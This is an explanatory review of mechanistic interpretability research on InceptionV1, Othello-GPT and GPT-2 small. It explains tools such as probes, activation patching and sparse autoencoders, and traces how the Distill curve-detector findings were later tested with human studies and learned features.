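# How interpretability findings about the same neural network change as the tools improve: InceptionV1, Othello-GPT and GPT-2 small

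## The three networks, the tools, and the ways a finding can change

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training process sets the constants in those steps, called weights, so the network's engineers can print every number in it and still not know what the numbers do. Interpretability researchers propose answers, such as that a particular unit responds to a certain shape or that a particular layer stores a certain fact. Work that tries to trace the internal steps from input to output is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among its goals, so the accuracy of these answers matters for safety.

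Interpretability findings are hard to check because there is no answer key. One check is to study the same network again later with a better tool. This works best on a fixed model, meaning a trained network whose weights no longer change. Suppose one team reports that a unit detects dogs, and three years later another team reports that it detects fur. Both reports may be true if the later team trained its own copy of the network, since two training runs can produce different units in the same position. But if both teams studied the same weights, the disagreement must come from a different method, a different set of test photographs, or a different meaning of "detects".

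Researchers have returned to three fixed models for years: the image classifier InceptionV1, the game model Othello-GPT and the language model GPT-2 small.

### The networks

InceptionV1 began as an entry in the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition contest, under the team name GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the design. The network takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". Its training set had about 1.2 million labelled photographs. It has 22 layers of weights, and the layer-by-layer counts add up to roughly 6.8 million.

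Most of those layers are convolutional, meaning the network applies one small set of weights at every position of a grid laid over the image. A "neuron" in InceptionV1 is therefore a single detector copied to every grid position. The layer called mixed3b has 480 neurons, each repeated over a 28 by 28 grid. From the third stage on, the network consists of "Inception modules", which run filters of several sizes side by side and stack their outputs. The online journal Distill, which began a series of articles on InceptionV1 in 2020, estimated that the network has around 10,000 unique neurons and judged that a group of people could go through them one at a time.

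The contest entry was seven networks, whose outputs Szegedy and colleagues averaged. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right category was missing from the five best guesses, was 6.67 percent, compared with 10.07 percent for a single network given one crop of each image. Through an oversight, all seven started from the same initial weights, but they differed in how images were sampled and ordered during training, and one was wider than the rest. Copies of a network can also differ. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, had to repair a popular conversion of the network to the PyTorch software library because the conversion had changed one normalisation layer, which changed the model's behaviour.

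Othello-GPT and GPT-2 small are both transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, for Othello, moves) and scores every candidate for the next token. At each position in the sequence it maintains a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it twice. The attention heads add information that they move from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then adds the result of a computation on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

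h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. Since each layer only adds, the final state is the starting state plus a sum of separate contributions. That makes it meaningful to ask what one head or one MLP contributed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to continue games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A square can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square. The network gets only this list, without the discs' colours, the rules or the shape of the board.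 Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where the starting discs are. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its total size as 25.3 million weights.

Othello-GPT is the name of several networks. Li and colleagues trained a "synthetic" model on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a "championship" model on four-fifths of about 140,000 games between human experts. To test for memorisation, they also trained a version on games that never open with the move C5. The synthetic model's top prediction is an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, and the championship model's is illegal 5.17 percent of the time. Some later studies use the original weights. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023),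 for example, uses the synthetic model exactly as Li and colleagues released it. Other studies train new models. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven different language models on the game. A result from a retrained model can show how common a structure is across networks, but it cannot settle whether an earlier claim about the synthetic model was correct.

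GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models in Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It learned to predict the next token in WebText, a training set of slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the set. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all), and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. It takes up to 1,024 tokens at once and chooses among 50,257 possible tokens. The paper lists 117 million weights, a figure that still appears in the literature, but the notes to the published code, OpenAI's *gpt-2*, correct it to 124 million and attribute the difference to a counting error. The model card for the released weights, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, records more than 10 million downloads in one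 month.

The three networks differ in how easily outsiders can obtain or recreate their training data, which affects which tests are possible. The ImageNet photographs are available, and anyone can generate more random Othello games. OpenAI never published WebText, so a researcher looking for the passages that most strongly activate some part of GPT-2 small must search other text instead.

### The tools

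The oldest approach is to interpret one neuron at a time. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network outputs on a given input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for a bicycle wheel, 8 for a clock face and 0 for a brick wall. A reasonable first guess is that it responds to round things. The researcher can then draw plain circles of various sizes and see whether they also excite the neuron. The researcher can also use feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to push the activation as high as possible. If spokes appear, wheels become a better guess. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, recommend using such methods together. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation, which is causal evidence, while real photographs show what the neuron responds to in practice. Gorton samples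 photographs from ten levels of activation, because the few strongest examples can suggest a simpler interpretation than the rest support.

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, for example wheels and human ears. Researchers therefore distinguish neurons from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Depending on the study, they look for a feature in a neuron, in a direction (a fixed weighted combination of neurons) or in a curved surface in the space of possible activations.

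Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, suppose a network with two neurons could represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can set to zero. The two neurons can therefore represent all three features, and both neurons are polysemantic. But when two features occur together at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features seldom coincide. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to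 give every feature its own.

A probe is a classifier that learns to read a property, chosen in advance by the researcher, from a model's activations, while the model itself stays unchanged. For one square of the Othello board, a probe takes the residual stream after some move and outputs "black", "white" or "empty". A linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe, such as a small two-layer network, can also combine them in more complicated ways. For example, if two activations are each either 0 or 1, and a square is black exactly when one is 1 and the other is 0, no weighted sum with a cut-off can separate the cases, but a two-layer probe can. Because a strong enough probe may compute something that the model never computes, Li and colleagues also trained probes on a network with random weights as a baseline. Even an accurate linear probe shows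 only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to intervene in the computation.

Ablation, the crudest way to intervene on a network, replaces a component's output to see what breaks. The replacement can be zero, an average, or a value from another input. Suppose a head's output is always 9, 10 or 11. Setting it to zero removes the information in the variation, but it also gives later layers a value they never normally receive, which may be enough to make them fail. Setting it to 10 removes only the variation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, used averages for this reason. An average depends on the sentences used to compute it, so the result of this kind of ablation is always relative to that reference set.

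Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produces on one specific other input. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right completion. The researcher runs the model on the changed sentence, saves the output of one attention head, then runs the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the score for "Mary" drops and the score for "John" rises, the head's output carries information that affects the choice of name. If neither score changes, the head may be irrelevant, or another component may be doing the same job.

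Circuit extraction combines many such experiments. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Olah and colleagues describe circuits in terms of features and the weights between them, while Wang and colleagues use coarser components such as attention heads. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the result matches the full model, which is called faithfulness. For example, if the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", and the model with only ten heads left intact scores "Mary" 3.6 points above, the ten heads recover 90 percent of the effect. Wang and colleagues also require completeness, meaning that the circuit includes every part the model uses for the task, and minimality, meaning that it includes no unnecessary parts. A faithful circuit can still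 be incomplete. If two heads do the same job, a circuit with only one of them may score perfectly on faithfulness but leave out half of the mechanism.

The newest of the basic tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), looks for features without a list of properties to start from. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation x of the fixed model as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

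Here b is a constant bias, each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, and each f(x) is the zero or positive strength of that direction on the given input. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as x has numbers. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, so that only a few directions are active at a time.

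Suppose an SAE has a bias of zero and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions reproduce the activation (3, 4) exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on the third alone. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the single direction. The penalty also makes the strength slightly too low. With only the third direction active, at strength f, the SAE minimises (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage, and several newer kinds of SAE are designed to avoid it. An SAE learns its dictionary in training, and the result depends on its size, its λ and its random start, so two SAEs can give different lists of features for the same model.

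### Five outcomes for an earlier claim

A later study can refute, narrow, re-describe, extend or uphold an earlier claim. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the claim "neuron 12 detects dogs".

| Outcome | Status of the earlier claim | What the later study finds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | It is false. | Neuron 12 responds to lawns. It is silent for dogs indoors and active for empty gardens. |
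| Narrowed | It is true of fewer cases. | Neuron 12 responds to dogs that face the camera and to no others. |
| Re-described | It is true, but other units state it better. | A direction across 30 neurons, with neuron 12 the largest part, tracks dogs more accurately than neuron 12 alone. |
| Extended | It is true but incomplete. | Neuron 12 detects dogs, and neuron 45 also does, in a separate pathway. |
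| Upheld | A later method confirms it. | Ablating neuron 12 makes the classifier fail on dogs and on nothing else. |

The ways a finding can change correspond roughly to the stages of reverse engineering. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. When a test fails, they write, researchers must improve either the breakdown or the description. A better description of the same parts tends to refute or narrow the old claim, while a better breakdown tends to re-describe it.

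The verdict on a finding also depends on how strong the original claim was. If neuron 12 turns out to respond to buses as well as dogs, the claim "neuron 12 detects dogs" needs to be extended, while "neuron 12 detects only dogs" is false. Papers often contain both versions, a careful one in the body and a bolder one in the abstract, so one later experiment can uphold the first and refute the second.

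## InceptionV1, 2017 to 2021: explaining the network neuron by neuron

Most of the Distill series on InceptionV1 came from OpenAI's small Clarity team. In *Zoom In*, the opening essay of March 2020, Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that each one corresponds to a direction, often a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand as rigorously as the features. The third, which the essay calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. *Zoom In* calls the claims "deliberately speculative" and compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

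Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Some held that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, and others that researchers had been misled about the neurons that seemed to have meanings. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) used neuron 409 of layer mixed4b to show the problem. Photographs of dogs' heads activate it, but they might also activate a detector for snouts or for the kind of fur found on heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which favours the interpretation that the neuron detects dogs' heads.

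Olah and colleagues admitted that they had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four architectures, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Universality is a claim about many networks, so later work on the same InceptionV1 weights can test only the other two claims.

### A catalogue of neurons

The team began with the first five layers, which contain 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. For each neuron, they looked at an image optimized to activate it, photographs that activated it, and its strongest connections to neighbouring layers. They then sorted the neurons into families, such as edge detectors that differ only in angle.

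Some families were easy to guess in advance, including edges, colour contrasts and small circles, but others surprised the team. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the boundary between an object and a blurred background. The team also corrected some automatic labels by inspecting neurons by hand. A method that labels neurons by what they correlate with had matched neuron 372 of mixed3b to cats, but the team thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

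Olah estimated in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. These figures were the team's own assessment, and it had written entire articles about a few neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. The team considered some families of neurons real, but described many others as categories of convenience or as guesses. In mixed3b, the last of the five early layers, many neurons had no simple description. Some seemed to be early versions of detectors for animal body parts, but they also responded to many other things.

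### Ten curve detectors

The team tested one family of ten neurons in mixed3b much more thoroughly than the rest. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They made a good test case because most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that a researcher can trace its connections back to the pixels. The work took months, though the team had expected it to take a week.

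"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, so the team separated four claims:

- Causality: the curves themselves excite the neurons, and not something that merely tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neurons respond to curves of many radii, regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
- Purity: the neurons have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, the ten neurons cover all orientations.

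Feature visualization gave the first evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire. Every image optimized to activate the neurons contained curves, even when the optimization also rewarded variety among the images. If a neuron had responded equally to curves and, say, faces, some of its images should have contained faces. But the team pointed out that optimization would miss a second kind of stimulus if the neuron responded to it only weakly.

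To look for weak responses, the team used ImageNet photographs and focused on one of the ten neurons, number 379 (usually written 3b:379). Like other neurons in the network, it computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. The sum averages about −200, and the neuron is active in only about 11 percent of cases. Activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. The team sampled image patches at random from each level of the sum. The patches with the highest values contained curves like the one in the optimized image, and those with weakly positive values contained flatter or slightly rotated curves. Patches with values near zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

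Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The team could check this because the weighted sum splits exactly into contributions from neurons in the previous layer. For example, an earlier neuron with activation 3 and a weight of 20 contributes 60. The team used feature visualization again to turn these contributions into pictures, which showed that the curves in the photographs were activating the neuron.

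One team member then labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images without a curve. The groups separated clearly by activation, but the neuron was also active for many images where he had seen no curve. The team checked which parts of those images contributed to the activation and found faint curves in many of them. The labeller had struggled to judge such curves because staring at hundreds of arcs gave him afterimages. The team concluded that in these cases the neuron was better at detecting curves than a person.

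Strong activations are so rare that most of the images he had labelled as curves barely activated 3b:379 or did not activate it at all. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors. Instead of publishing the usual figures for how many curves a detector finds and how many of its detections are right, it weighted each activation by its size. Suppose a neuron outputs 400 on 1 percent of patches, 10 on another 9 percent and zero on the rest. Its average activation is 4 + 0.9 = 4.9, so the rare strong activations supply 82 percent of the average. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55 percent of the average activation of 3b:379.

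The team considered this consistent with a real curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. That may be right, but 45 percent is a large share to account for in this way, and the evidence for labelling errors came from the neuron's own inputs, not from a second person's labels. Purity had the weakest support of the four claims.

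Drawn curves provided much better evidence for generality, because the team could vary one property at a time. Simple drawings raised 3b:379's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neuron responded most strongly to drawings close to the optimized image in orientation and curvature, and changing the colour or filling made little difference. The team also drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to any shape that pointed the right way. An angle excited it somewhat when either side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and most when the whole angle resembled that curve. The response grew as the team rounded off the corner.

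In the same drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile, found similar behaviour as early as the network's second layer, and expected that a search over all possible pixel changes would find worse cases. The detectors therefore generalise broadly across drawings, but a particular curve can still get an unexpectedly weak response.

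To test the claim that the curve detectors form a family covering all orientations, the team took photographs that activated one detector, rotated them and recorded the activations of all ten neurons. The tuning curves, which plot activation against orientation, overlapped, with one neuron's activation rising as the previous one's fell. *Zoom In* describes the family as covering the full 360 degrees, but the detailed measurements showed two large gaps in mixed3b and some smaller ones. The team attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill the gaps. If so, the ten neurons alone do not cover all orientations, and the family must include more neurons for the claim to hold.

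### Reading the circuit and rebuilding it

All of these tests show only what a neuron does on the images somebody chose. The weights determine what it does on every possible image, so an explanation of the weights could in principle cover images nobody has tested.

Layer mixed3a, just before mixed3b, has its own simpler curve detectors. Each of these connects to each later curve detector through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity in the early detector excites the later one at positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron in effect adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the path of a larger one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along that path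 are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way inhibits the later neuron.

The pattern rotates from one detector to the next. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this saves researchers a lot of work, because understanding one member of a family means approximately understanding them all. They illustrated this with four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, which they chose for their clean weights. They also warned that one neuron in a family may be wired slightly differently, or have an exception that the shared template hides.

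*Zoom In* acknowledges two simplifications. The displayed grids multiply together the weights of two successive steps and ignore the operation between them that sets negative values to zero. The team also did not understand the role of many smaller weights. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that the curve-shaped grids were an orderly part of a more complicated mechanism.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, answered part of this doubt by building curve detectors from scratch. Olah had already shown a version of the rebuild in his talk. In the paper's account of the mechanism, edge filters combine into short line segments, which combine into longer lines and early curves, and then into the final curve detectors. The team wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, following their description of the algorithm instead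 of copying the trained values. They then showed the same drawn curves to the rebuilt and trained neurons, and the two sets of activations approximately matched across a range of radii and orientations.

In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that this circuit has about 50,000 weights. He says the team inserted its hand-made neurons into InceptionV1 and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but he warns that he specialises in language models and may have made errors about image models.

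This rebuild is stronger evidence than any collection of images. Someone can correctly label a neuron a "curve detector" while being wrong about how it works. To write the program, the team had to specify every connection it included, and a serious mistake about how lines combine into curves would probably have produced neurons that failed on the drawings. The rebuild shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves. It cannot show that the natural neurons do nothing else, because the program leaves out the small weights, which might implement a second function, so the neurons' purity remained as uncertain as before. The artificial neurons also handled colour and texture less well, and Nanda lists a version that includes colour among the problems still to solve.

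A more direct check is to edit the network and predict the result. InceptionV1 has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. They inhibit each other over several layers before feeding into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah reported that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. An error this specific supports the account of what the detector does.

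Olah and colleagues also tried to predict what a different network would learn. For the equivariance article, they trained a new network loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. Its accuracy was "abysmal", but it developed curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur, much like the families in InceptionV1. They presented this as a successful prediction and as some protection against fooling themselves. Because the network was new, the result mainly supports universality.

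### Neurons with several meanings

The neuron-by-neuron approach worked less well deeper in the network. Neuron 4e:55, in layer mixed4e, which had already appeared in a 2017 Distill article on feature visualization, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it detects a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because optimizing images to activate it produced whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and a researcher cannot examine them one at a time.

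One circuit suggested where the mixture comes from. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its patch with windows at the top. The next layer has no neuron for cars alone and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network detected cars separately before mixing them with dogs, the mixture probably isn't a failure to tell them apart. "Zoom In" proposed superposition as the explanation. A layer with n neurons has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so it can represent more features than it has neurons. Cars and dogs can share neurons with little confusion because they seldom appear in the same place.

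Because of superposition, the team could also have described every neuron correctly and still missed some features. Olah asked in his talk whether there are "hidden features" that nobody sees because each is always a small part of many neurons. The team's estimate that it understood 80 percent of the early layers was a share of neurons, and nobody knew what share of the features that represented.

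Even a neuron with a single meaning could be hard to describe. Neuron 406 of layer mixed4a looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responded at two other angles. Judging from photographs, it seemed to detect the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the team redescribed it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. The team used this case to show how subjective interpretation can be where a network moves from abstract shapes to objects.

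### Curves in one branch

The last finding from this period is that related features can be concentrated in one branch of a layer. In the Inception module mixed3b, the branch with 5 by 5 filters has 96 of the 480 neurons. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that this branch contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons, including the detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. If each of these neurons had an independent one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability of finding all 30 there would be 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. In mixed3a, the 5 by 5 branch specialises in colour. It has 32 of the 256 neurons and contains all nine that distinguish black and white from colour.

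Chance clearly doesn't explain this, but filter size might, since a larger filter can fit more of a curve. The paper considers this possibility, but argues that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with fairly similar features, so if size alone mattered, the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3a should also contain curve detectors. It suggests that specialisation reinforces itself during training. Once the early part of a branch produces pieces of curves, the later part has more use for them, which favours more curve pieces. However, the count of 30 relies on the team's own catalogue and includes only features that an individual neuron represents, so it would miss a curve feature spread thinly over neurons in the other branches.

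At the end of the curve study, the team explained why it trusted its conclusions: "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big." Anyone with the same weights can check this prediction. The reasoning depends on the perspectives being reasonably independent, and several were not. The team used feature visualization to find what excited a neuron, to picture the contributions of earlier neurons and to label neurons when it read circuits, so a flaw in that method could have affected all three. Later researchers tested feature visualization itself, and Gorton found additional curve detectors in the orientations that the ten neurons had not covered.

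## InceptionV1, 2021 to 2026: testing the images and replacing neurons with learned features

From 2020, a group based mainly in Tübingen measured how much people can learn about a neuron from optimized images. Gorton and others re-examined InceptionV1 using sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### What people can predict from optimized images

A person who knows what a neuron responds to should be able to predict which photographs will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used the Distill team's code and trained weights. In that version of the network, one branch of layer mixed4a has 204 neurons instead of the 208 in the published design. They scored each image by averaging a neuron's activation over all grid positions.

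In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it as little as possible. These reference images were either optimized or ImageNet photographs. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that strongly activated the neuron. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

Ten people who knew this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons. Borowski and colleagues picked 36 of the neurons at random and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent with photographs. Photographs also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

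In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons, the gap widened to 72 percent against 91 percent. When participants saw only one reference image, the scores were 65 and 73 percent. The ten experts among the participants did no better than the others. In the first experiment, the hand-picked neurons were not significantly easier than the random ones, which is some evidence that the published examples were not unusually favorable.

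Photographs had an advantage in this test because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this, but point out that researchers usually explain a neuron to understand how it behaves on natural images. They also found that optimized images activate a neuron about ten times as strongly as photographs do. When they stopped the optimization at a natural level of activation, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. The clear images that researchers publish therefore show a neuron in a state it almost never reaches in ordinary use.

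This experiment did not test the main argument for optimized images, that they provide causal evidence. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square in one copy to make the activation as low as possible, and in the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who has learned that a neuron responds to snouts should pick the copy where the snout is still visible.

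The study used 18 of the neurons from the earlier experiment and five groups of 50 online workers. One group saw optimized images as references, another saw photographs and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw photographs blurred except for the most important patch, and the fifth saw no references.

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred | 66% to 67% |
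| None | 60% |

Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers. A simple rule, always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, scored 63 percent without any references. Optimized images therefore gave people a little causal information, but no more than photographs did.

The square is a crude intervention because its size is fixed and it may not cover exactly the part of the photograph that matters. Scores also varied widely between neurons, with most close to chance or slightly above it and a few much higher. The curve detector 3b:379 was not among the 18 neurons or the 45 in Borowski's first experiment, so these averages do not show how well people would do on a neuron that the Distill team had studied for months.

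Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether newer and larger networks are easier to interpret than InceptionV1. They repeated the first kind of test on nine networks with up to 89 million weights, including some trained on 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder.

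A comparison between networks cannot revise a claim about one set of weights. But these researchers also made the task harder, and the results affect how much any of the scores mean. They chose the two photographs from less extreme points in a neuron's range than before. In the mildest version, the photographs came from around the 99th percentile of activation and the matching percentile at the low end. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimized images. People who can recognise the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly may therefore know little about how it responds to the rest.

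The researchers ran this harder version only on two variants of another network, ResNet-50. The test also assumes that each neuron represents one feature, so people might fail it because the neuron is polysemantic and not because the images are poor. Even so, the result is a reason to trust the work on 3b:379 more than most of the Distill catalogue, because that work covered every level of activation.

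### How the network processes optimized images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the images without asking people to interpret them. They used the last layer of a standard InceptionV1, where each unit's role is known because it scores one category. For each category, they made an optimized image, ran it through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same category. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the neurons rank in a similar order from least to most active for both images.

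They scaled the results so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 the similarity between photographs of different categories. If the network processes an optimized image of a cat the same way as a photograph of one, the optimized image should score close to 1 in every layer. The optimized images scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where an optimized cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than to photographs of pizza. Their scores rose only in the last third.

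Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images, which is a broader claim than they tested. An optimized image of a cat may have odd colours and textures, so the earliest layers could reasonably respond to it in unusual ways. The researchers accept this for simple features, but they argue that middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should still treat it like a cat. The result is therefore a serious problem for optimized images of whole categories. It is weaker evidence about optimized images for curve detectors, because mixed3b is an early layer and there are fewer layers before it in which the network could process an image unusually.

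They also proved that the most and least activating images guarantee little about how a neuron responds to other images. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a researcher who has the exact images that produce 0 and 10 must predict the activation for a new photograph. Always answering 5 would never be off by more than 5. They showed that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any neuron, there is another possible neuron with the same extreme images and values that responds very differently to other images, so the two images alone cannot show which neuron the researcher has.

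The researchers then asked for less: whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The images cannot guarantee a right answer to that either. Guarantees exist only for functions that are much simpler than a neuron in a large network:

- If the function is constant, the images are enough to predict everything.
- If the function is a straight line and its input is a single number, the images are again enough. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers.
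- If the function is known to change very slowly as the input changes, the images can show whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem is about the worst case, and Borowski's participants did much better than that. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has only the extreme images, but for the curve detectors, the Distill team had also measured the responses between the extremes.

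Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. They recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. The curve study had done this, but most neurons in the catalogue were never checked with other methods.

Newer methods try to fix the images themselves. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers match the distribution of those from real photographs, instead of maximizing activation. It gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron. This discourages repeated patterns and unnatural colours, and participants in a user study found the results easier to understand. The researchers tested five newer networks but not InceptionV1, so the labels from 2020 have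 not been checked against these improved images.

### Features instead of neurons

All of these experiments tried to explain neurons. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* instead tried to explain directions that an SAE had learned.

Before training any SAEs, Gorton checked that she had the right network. Lucent, a popular library for feature visualization, includes a copy of InceptionV1 that its developers had converted from TensorFlow to PyTorch. She ran both versions and found small differences in a layer that rescales activations. She reported that these differences "significantly modify model behaviour", corrected them and submitted the correction to the library. The uncorrected copy has the right trained weights but performs a different computation, so if a study that used it disagreed with the Distill articles, the cause could be the conversion rather than a better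 method.

Gorton trained SAEs on the same five early layers that the Distill team had catalogued. She ran the ImageNet training photographs through the network and took activations from ten grid positions in each. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often. Each SAE trained on 5 billion activations, and its dictionary had two to eight times as many directions as there were neurons. In mixed3b, she used only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, where *Branch Specialization* had located all the curve-related neurons. The dictionary for that branch has 768 directions, eight for each of the branch's 96 neurons.

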